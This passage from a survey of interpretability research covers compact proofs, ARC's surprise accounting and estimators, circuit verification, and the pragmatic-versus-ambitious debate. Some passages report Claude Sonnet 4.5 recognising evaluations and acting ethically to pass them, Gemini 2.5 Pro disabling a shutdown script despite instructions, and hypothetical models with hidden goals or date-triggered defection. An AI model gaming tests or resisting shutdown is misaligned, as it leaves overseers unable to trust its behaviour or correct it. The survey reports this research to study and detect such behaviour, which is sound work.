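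Finally, there are 64 × 64 attention scores, one for each pair of last number and attended number. The last number hardly matters, so a single list of 64 scores reproduces most of this table. The proofs that need the least computation use such a list and bound the error, and they simplify the direct route in a similar way.

| Cases the proof checks | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
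|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The same, with much smaller numbers treated alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with attention scores and direct route simplified | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last proof costs about as much as the one above it because the copying step still needs its full calculation.

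The reduction in computation is much larger for longer sequences. Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof that checks sequences with at most three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. The model's true accuracy, estimated by sampling, is about 99.5%.

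A fact about the model can also improve a bound without extra computation. Suppose two quantities both depend on the largest number. When it is even they are 10 and −10, and when it is odd they are both 0. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives 0 − 10 = −10. Someone who knows what the quantities mainly depend on can avoid this error by combining the matching parts before taking the minimum. Without such a step, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

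The quality of the explanation also matters. Among proofs that replaced the table of attention scores with a simpler approximation, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose scores the approximation fitted better, and in the clearest case the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. Across all the proofs, however, those that used more of the explanation had looser bounds. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression, where a shorter description usually loses more information. Comparing two explanations fairly therefore requires proofs that take similar amounts of computation.

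### Errors without a pattern

The proofs that take the least computation have loose bounds mainly because of small errors in the attention scores. The table of scores is the product of four matrices. For one model, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns, which they could calculate exactly, from these matrices and looked for a limit on what was left. The leftover part could raise a smaller number's score relative to the largest number's, but it could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Neighbouring numbers' scores differ by about 7 in the same units, so an error of this size does little harm.

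But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices together, which the proof was meant to avoid. It takes less computation to work out how much each matrix can stretch a list of numbers and multiply the four results. These are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which gives a limit of 43 on the difference. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation gives a limit of 2,732, several times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63. The researchers used a better inequality to reduce this limit to 97 with similarly little computation, but that was still about 50 times the true error.

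The errors could reach these limits only if the direction that one matrix stretches most were also the direction that the next one stretches most, and so on through all four. The leftover parts look like noise and in practice don't line up, but a proof has to allow for the possibility unless someone can rule it out. Mean ablation gives the unexplained parts of the network their average values, while a proof has to give them the worst values they could have, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

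The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to cover every interaction between a network's parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour, and it is hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, the digits of π appear to be evenly distributed, but mathematicians have considered a proof of this out of reach. ARC therefore works on a weaker standard, which assumes there is no further structure until someone finds it.

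### Proofs about larger models

By 2026, researchers had applied formal methods to more realistic networks, but the new results give less information about the whole model than a bound on its accuracy would.

People wrote the proofs about largest-number models by hand, as they did later ones about networks that do group arithmetic. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof tracks the reconstruction error through the model. If the error before a layer is at most ε, and the layer magnifies differences by at most a factor of K, the error after it is at most Kε plus any new error from that layer. With K = 2, no initial error and a new error of 1 at each layer, the bounds after the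 first four layers would be 1, 3, 7 and 15.

Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, but the proof counts only the strongest. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron made up 30% of the total on average. The researchers raised this to 80% by changing how they trained the crosscoder, but reconstruction error increased by 20%. They obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model, and they say the method works only in principle.

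Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with the model it came from. They take a set of images and let the pixels vary continuously within narrow limits, which gives infinitely many inputs. They then join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and use an existing verification program to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount. Another version of the check keeps the image fixed and varies the activations that replace the rest of the network. Faithfulness scores depend on the choice of ablation, and this version partly addresses that problem because its result covers a range of replacement values.

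The experiments used small image classifiers on four datasets. Of the circuits chosen by testing sample inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful under every permitted change to the pixels. The new method guarantees this for every circuit it finds, and its circuits are only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the sampling method, but took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

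Hadad and colleagues also study what it means for a circuit to have no unnecessary parts. Suppose two components cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so both look necessary, but removing both changes nothing. They prove that, under certain conditions, a search that removes one component at a time will not leave such a pair behind. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search result is stable, by leaving out components whose place in the circuit is uncertain. Neither guarantee covers what the components do.

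*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver to check claims about what a circuit computes. One task is to close a quotation with the mark that matches the opening one, and the proposed explanation is a short program. The solver either proves that the circuit and the program always make the same choice on a stated set of inputs, or finds a counterexample. It also checks that irrelevant text makes no difference, that every connection matters for at least one input, and that small changes to the final activations never change the choice. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, circuits for quotation marks and brackets passed all four checks on 128 inputs each. In a separate test, a program agreed with a circuit on every example in a dataset, but the solver found an input on which they differed.

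Circuits extracted from a model the size of GPT-2 were not exact enough. One with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new quotation prompts, and the bracket circuit was always right only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani therefore changed the model, replacing the attention of selected heads with short programs and adjusting only those heads' remaining weights. A circuit with three connections then passed all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts. The proof applies to this altered model, and Somani does not claim that the original works the same way. The altered model also has another way to reach the answer, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts with the new heads disabled. Apart from the guarantee about small changes to the activations, the result is closer to running every input than to a compact proof, because the solver handled the prompts one at a time.

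### Whether a loose bound means a poor explanation

One objection to measuring explanations this way is that an idea can be right even if the proof based on it is long or its bound is loose. "The model attends to the largest number and copies it" describes all 151 models well, but the proofs that rely most on this description guarantee only 28% to 70% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time.

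Gross replies that when people can't shorten a proof, they lack some understanding of the mechanism. In the copying step, for example, the model has to represent 64 different numbers in only 32 dimensions and still output the right one. Gross and colleagues could correctly say that the model copies the number, but they did not know how the weights do this, and they could not find a short proof that they do. An ablation experiment could show that the copying step matters without revealing this gap in understanding.

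The reply is less convincing about noise. If the leftover parts of the matrices have no pattern, there may be nothing more to understand about them, and someone who understood the model completely could still be able to prove only a loose bound. Gross himself asks whether anyone wants an explanation of the noise. The bound also depends on how skilfully someone writes the proof. One proof that simplified only the direct route guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003% with a standard inequality. A better inequality raised this to 63.3%, with the same description of the model and about the same amount of computation.

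A loose bound therefore doesn't show whether the explanation or the proof is at fault. One way to find out is to search for actual errors as well as prove a limit on them. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) do this for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features, and for transcoders, which approximate an MLP in a similar way. Researchers often base their explanations on these stand-ins. For each layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff used a verification program to compute an upper limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the real layer when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms. They then searched for inputs that made the difference large, to see how large it could actually get.

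Both figures rose in later layers, so the stand-ins were less faithful there, and the rise in the upper limit did not come only from a weak proof. Ladner and Althoff had to examine each layer separately because their verification methods can't yet handle the whole model. In the largest-number model, by contrast, the actual error in the attention scores was 1.85, while the limit that took the least computation to prove was 2,732. The approximation was good, and nearly all of the difference came from the proof.

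## Predicting a network's outputs from its weights without sampling

ARC tries to estimate what a network's unexplained parts do, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst they could do. It wrote an estimator for the largest-number model that roughly follows the reasoning of one of the proofs, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were, although an estimate, unlike a proved bound, can be wrong.

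ARC calls the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic explanation. It presumes there is no structure beyond what has already been pointed out, and its conclusion changes when someone points out more. For example, if we presume that the digits of π have no pattern, we would estimate that a tenth of them are 0, and we would have to revise that estimate if someone found a pattern.

Circuit researchers already use heuristic explanations informally. Suppose a researcher explains a curve detector by the weights that connect it to an earlier curve detector. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that some other neuron cancels the earlier detector's effect. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

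ARC does not require explanations that people can understand, although most interpretability researchers want them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation as a text in a formal language, which may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm called an estimator uses this text and the weights to predict, for example, how often the network will give a certain answer. ARC does not try to make explanations illuminating, and judges them mainly by a strict version of concision.

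### Surprise accounting

That measure, which ARC calls surprise accounting, has a simple formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are measured in bits. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice, and an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the facts the explanation uses that could have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has the explanation.

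ARC works through the example of a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates. A final gate combines the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as easily have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time given random inputs. Knowing this reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. Stating that the gate is OR and not AND takes one bit.

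The NOT gates also have a pattern. Each of the 15 places in the top half where a NOT gate could go has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one place has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both places have one or neither does. Matching signals in the two halves therefore start out as opposites. If the AND and OR gates were random, this correlation would roughly halve at each layer, from −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. The final gate would then output TRUE 78.125% of the time instead of 75%.

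Wherever the top half of the circuit has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes the bottom half the negation of the top half. A statement of the form "this or not this" is always true, so the circuit's output is no longer surprising.

| What the explanation includes | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
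| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Adding the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the complete explanation depends on it. A researcher who kept only findings that brought an immediate improvement might have discarded this pattern.

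The example also shows when someone could stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its negation, which fixed 23 yes-or-no choices. The explanation also uses 23 bits, so we have no reason to expect one that uses fewer. For a trained network, the corresponding quantity is the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than this quantity.

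Surprise accounting makes explanations easy to compare because the two parts of its total are in the same units, unlike the length and tightness of a compact proof. It also applies to memorised facts, for which a plain list may be the only explanation available. The list is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Matching random sampling

In practice, ARC mostly uses a different test, which it considers easier to pass. An estimator that works from an explanation should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is the usual way to estimate how often a network is right: run it on N random inputs and count the correct outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 1,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points.

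ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, π an explanation of it, and G the estimator. G may use as much computation as about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its estimate has to satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)],

where x is a random input. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² samples. ARC conjectures that every architecture has such an estimator, and that every set of weights has a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights.

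Anyone could satisfy this condition as stated by writing the correct average into the explanation π. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires accurate estimates on average over random contexts. An explanation of limited length is too short to list a separate answer for each context. This brings the conjecture closer to Woodward's view that a good explanation answers a range of questions.

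G also has to be mechanistic, a word ARC uses without a formal definition. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives the usual rule of thumb in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and running it on 100 of those inputs gives 1 every time. A pollster would estimate the average at 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would count the 100 known outputs and keep its estimate of 0 for the other 924, giving an average of 100/1,024, or about 0.1.

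ARC argues that if the network really does output 1 every time, that regularity would have a short explanation, and the estimator should predict 1 only once it has that explanation. This rule looks perverse in such a case, but it comes from a worry about AI systems that behave well whenever people are likely to be checking. Good behaviour on a sample is weak evidence of how such a system behaves the rest of the time.

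ARC uses an example to show why an estimator under this restriction might do as well as sampling. A simple calculation predicts that a logic circuit with 100 inputs has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 samples. One possible cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. The explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Another possibility is that only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case there is nothing to explain about the 49%, so the explanation just states that only ten inputs matter, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations.

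If there is time to check only half of them, the estimator does only slightly better than sampling. That is why the general conjecture is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains where a network has a lot of structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the catastrophe once.

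### Networks with random weights

ARC started with untrained networks because every network begins untrained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated what networks with random weights output on average over random inputs, without running the networks.

The calculation is easy for a single neuron in the first layer. Suppose it has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron applies ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

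Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues describe them by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means, variances and covariances. The higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some order K, from those of the previous layer, and uses the last layer's means as the estimate. For a network with n neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. With K = 3, doubling n cuts the squared error to an eighth.

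Wu and colleagues prove that this method can reach the same squared error as sampling in about 1/n of the time. The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve, and so are the inputs.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- Each neuron applies a polynomial function, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to others.
- The squared error has to be small, on the order of 1/n² or less. For larger errors, they prove only that the method matches sampling.

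The result is also an average over random networks, so it gives no guarantee for any particular one.

Experiments with the more common ReLU function used networks of width 256. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they became worse than sampling when K reached 4. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

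The results on rare events matter most for ARC's purposes. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling before 2032 would probably miss the problem, no matter how many ordinary prompts people tried.

Wu and colleagues imitated a rare event by making the last layer of a four-layer network output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. For events much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling with 5,695 runs is less accurate than guessing zero. With about the same computation, their method had a relative error below 30% for events around one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than every alternative they tried until the events were almost as rare as one in 57 million.

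A rare event in a random network, though, is an unusual combination of random numbers, and these networks contain nothing like a rule learned in training to recognise a date. Even without such rules, the method breaks down as networks get deeper. In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better methods, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers.

The method can ignore high-order cumulants in networks with random weights, where they are small, but training can make particular ones large. ARC hopes to specify which ones the estimator should track, and to update that choice at every training step. It compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which would carry the method from one training step to the next, does not exist yet.

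### AlgZoo

To see how difficult trained networks are to analyze, ARC studied very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for that task read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers and a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients. The coefficients depend on which of six regions of the input space the list falls in. In four regions, the larger coefficient always leads to the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. This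 gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or one in 13,000, which agrees with the measured rate.

This estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Under surprise accounting, the explanation takes 40 bits in total, with 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where one coefficient is larger, and about 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about 40 bits of selection, so it considers this network fully understood.

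The next network takes three numbers, has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC again went through the regions, but used approximate symmetries between them to avoid checking each one. Its estimate roughly matches sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less confident about it than about the smaller one.

Analysing each region separately is infeasible for the network that takes ten numbers, which has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC instead looked for what individual neurons compute. One neuron approximately computes the largest number before the latest one, and another computes how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others compute the maximum with one position left out, minus the latest number. Such maxima are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the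 9 gives 7, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maxima, and it is right 99% of the time.

Many interpretability researchers would call this an explanation. The study of curve detectors also ended with a hand-built network, and that network's match with the original was some of the study's best evidence. The match is weaker here, since the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. ARC also could not explain how the approximations add up to an error rate of 4.7%.

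ARC says estimating this network's accuracy as well as sampling does would be a major research breakthrough. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and checking the method on many altered copies. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, has since called progress on the challenge "fairly marginal".

Comparing predictions made from a network's weights with sampling tests whether the people who claim to understand the network know enough to predict its behaviour without running it. For the 432-parameter network, they don't know enough, even though a laptop can measure its accuracy in a moment.

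### Whether explanations exist and whether anyone can find them

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is "very likely". The second is that people can find such explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources, and he puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

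The belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics and physics. If simulated billiard balls gathered on one side of the table, people would look for a reason, and in Christiano's view they have eventually found one in essentially every such case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. Applied to a network, it means that if the weights produce behaviour very different from what an estimator for random weights predicts, some structure must account for the difference.

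Christiano hopes that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than discovering it. Gradient descent discovers a network's behaviour, so if he is right, a similar search with a similar amount of computation should be able to discover the explanation. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, including automatic explanations for networks trained on real data, before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

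The results so far help little in judging these odds. Random networks have no learned structure to find, and although ARC's researchers have not found an explanation of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, one may still exist.

One objection is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model associates March with April because people write about them together, and no analysis of the weights could reveal why people do that. An estimator would have to take such facts about the text as given, but it is unclear which facts should count. If "April often appears near March" needs no further explanation, someone could say the same of "the model behaves well when people ask it to", which is the kind of regularity ARC most wants to explain.

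ARC replies by treating the data and the model differently. Winer accepts sampling as a way to find out how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, because only measurement can show this. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, possibly by deceiving them, but nothing has optimised the world's data in this way. Christiano likewise wants to learn hypotheses about the data separately and then analyse mechanistically how the model behaves under them. This distinction is reasonable, but a language model's weights contain both facts about the world and procedures for using them, and ARC has not shown how to separate the two. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

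Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, an explanation might exist that no search of the weights could find in a reasonable time. Winer therefore thinks ARC has to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. One version of the matching sampling principle incorporates this idea by pairing every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that follows the same training run and takes a similar amount of time. Training and explaining a network would then take roughly twice as much computation as training it alone.

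The estimator may also have to rely on an explanation that it cannot verify. ARC imagines a training process that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracks this process can record that the network's high average is a fluke, but it cannot give a short proof of this from the weights. ARC is willing to accept such unverifiable statements as part of an explanation. In the proofs about the largest-number model, by contrast, a mistaken explanation could only make the bound worse.

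Readers of Christiano's post also asked what use an explanation would be if people couldn't read it, and one gave the example of a chess program. Christiano replied that an explanation should let people predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess or produce the statement "the model is trying to win". But if the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the predicted chance of winning would be lower there.

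A comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier account of the programme, praised ARC's ideas but asked for something less ambitious than a "universal theory of interpretability". The commenter wanted ARC to improve and test the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse models. ARC has since become more ambitious, though its claims are now easier to test. Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice for an estimator, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

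## Usefulness as the test of an explanation

ARC judges an explanation by whether it can match random sampling. Other interpretability researchers prefer tests closer to practical use, asking whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's failures or change its behaviour, and whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### The pragmatic and ambitious camps

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks because it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. One obstacle it lists is self-repair after ablation. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first.

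Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues that his team at DeepMind should stop pursuing complete understanding and judge its work by how useful it is on specific tasks. His main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic responded with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations or subtracting it from them. The vector is usually the difference between the model's activations on two prompts that differ in the relevant respect. When the researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best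 vector came from a single pair of prompts.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, which required no access to the network's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems but would be shut down before finishing them. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. The team investigated no further because this simple method had worked.

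Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares fixing a model without understanding it to repairing software by changing settings until it works. Nobody knows when such a repair will fail, and future models may differ greatly from current ones. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to foresee which changes would break it. Gao also thinks that understanding is most valuable for questions that a model's outputs can't answer, such as whether it is scheming against its developers.

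Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress, but he would measure the explanation itself, for example by its faithfulness under strict ablations. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, so there is plenty of room to improve. DeepMind's team would judge even full reverse-engineering by its results on tasks.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent aim, because AI systems contain far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter also saw no clear difference between this aim and pragmatic interpretability if the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods.

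Both camps have kept to their plans in 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that DeepMind's interpretability researchers have helped add probes to Gemini's defences against misuse. They also investigate suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model had malign intent. At ICML, a major machine-learning conference, OpenAI's researchers presented a method for making networks easier to understand. They train a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

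### Comparisons with simpler methods

Much of the pragmatists' evidence concerns sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving them, and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a given number of active features. Reconstruction error fell, but the team says it was unclear whether this helped with anything people wanted to do.

The team learned more by comparing linear probes with sparse probes. Both can classify texts by whether they have some property, but a linear probe can use every number in an activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. Because people can interpret those features, the team expected the sparse probe to depend less on accidents of its training examples and to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it generally did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models unlearn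 information, and in the Sonnet case they did not beat the simple steering vector. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, likewise found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering.

There are exceptions. DeepMind's team cites a study in which autoencoder features seemed to make better classifiers of personal information than the alternative, though they did worse on English-only data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Sieve, a set of autoencoders for computer code. Boosting features related to regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns, improved a model's performance on problems that needed such expressions.

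A method that loses to a linear probe may still be useful for discovery, because training a probe requires someone to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. Autoencoders have revealed things that researchers had not thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a person or place, and DeepMind's team still recommends them for discovery. But autoencoder features may not be the only readable units, or the best ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a transformer's ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as an autoencoder's features do.

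OpenAI compared models trained with sparse weights to ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed parts of each model until they had the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 86%. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense models, according to the OpenAI report quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*.

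Gao also compares the new circuits with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. That circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, while the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is uneven, because his colleagues built their models to be readable and GPT-2's developers did not. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* adds that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, so the method will probably never produce a leading model directly. The comparison shows that explanations can be much simpler for some networks than for others. A pragmatist would still ask what people can do with the smaller circuits.

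*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have disadvantages that competing methods don't, so if research is judged by its usefulness, the projects that continue will be those that beat the baseline, whether or not they produced any understanding. Research can also have benefits that nobody was aiming for. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. A test fixed in advance, such as steering GPT-2, would not have measured this benefit. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but wants them to check after a few weeks whether their findings make anything else possible.

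### Steering without knowing why

Usefulness is not enough to make something a good explanation. The steering vector for Sonnet is useful, but it does not show which parts of the network detect a test or how they change the model's choice of action. The vector came from a difference between two prompts, and DeepMind's team says approvingly that the researchers who used it had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening.

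Even someone who only wants a reliable safety audit needs to know why steering worked. Sonnet's misbehaviour may have risen to 8% because the model no longer recognised the tests and acted as it would have outside them, in which case the audit revealed a real problem. Or the vector may have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused misbehaviour Sonnet would never otherwise have shown. DeepMind's team raises this second possibility but thinks it unlikely. Both explanations fit the 8% figure, so the audit is useful only if the researchers have the right one. They could check by subtracting the same vector in situations that look nothing like a test, where removing awareness of testing should change little.

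People can also pass a test of understanding without understanding much. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. DeepMind's team admires this work but notes that the investigators had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. These searches identified the goal but would not explain how the model represents or pursues it.

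### Several virtues at once

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness as one of many virtues an explanation can have. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they combine four philosophical accounts of what makes one explanation better than another.

The Bayesian account favours explanations that make the observed data probable and were plausible to begin with. It also values precision, which means ruling out most of what might have happened. One of its less familiar virtues is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation accounts for several observations together:

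co-explanation = log [P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)].

Suppose researchers plan to disable one attention head and see whether two tasks fail. Under explanation A, each task has an independent 50% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 25%. Under explanation B, both tasks depend on the same mechanism, which has a 50% chance of involving this head. Each task still has a 50% chance of failing, but the two fail together, so the chance that both fail is also 50%. If both fail, B has one bit of co-explanation and A has none.

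The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's criteria for a good theory include accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that was not available when it was devised, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on practical tasks as an important form of fruitfulness.

How simple an explanation is depends on how one measures simplicity. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how few features are active at once. But naming 10 active features out of 1,000 takes about 100 bits, while naming 8 out of a million takes about 160, so the description with fewer active features is longer. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others found that measuring length in bits gives researchers a principled way to choose how many features an autoencoder should have, and that counting active features does not.

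From the physicist David Deutsch comes the idea that an explanation should be hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone is in the underworld would work as well with other gods. The tilt of the Earth's axis has no such replaceable details. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary when no small change to it would increase

log P(data | E) − complexity of E.

For example, a patch that improves the fit by 4 bits but takes 10 bits to state lowers this score by 6. Under the nomological account, explanations should also appeal to general laws, as Hempel thought.

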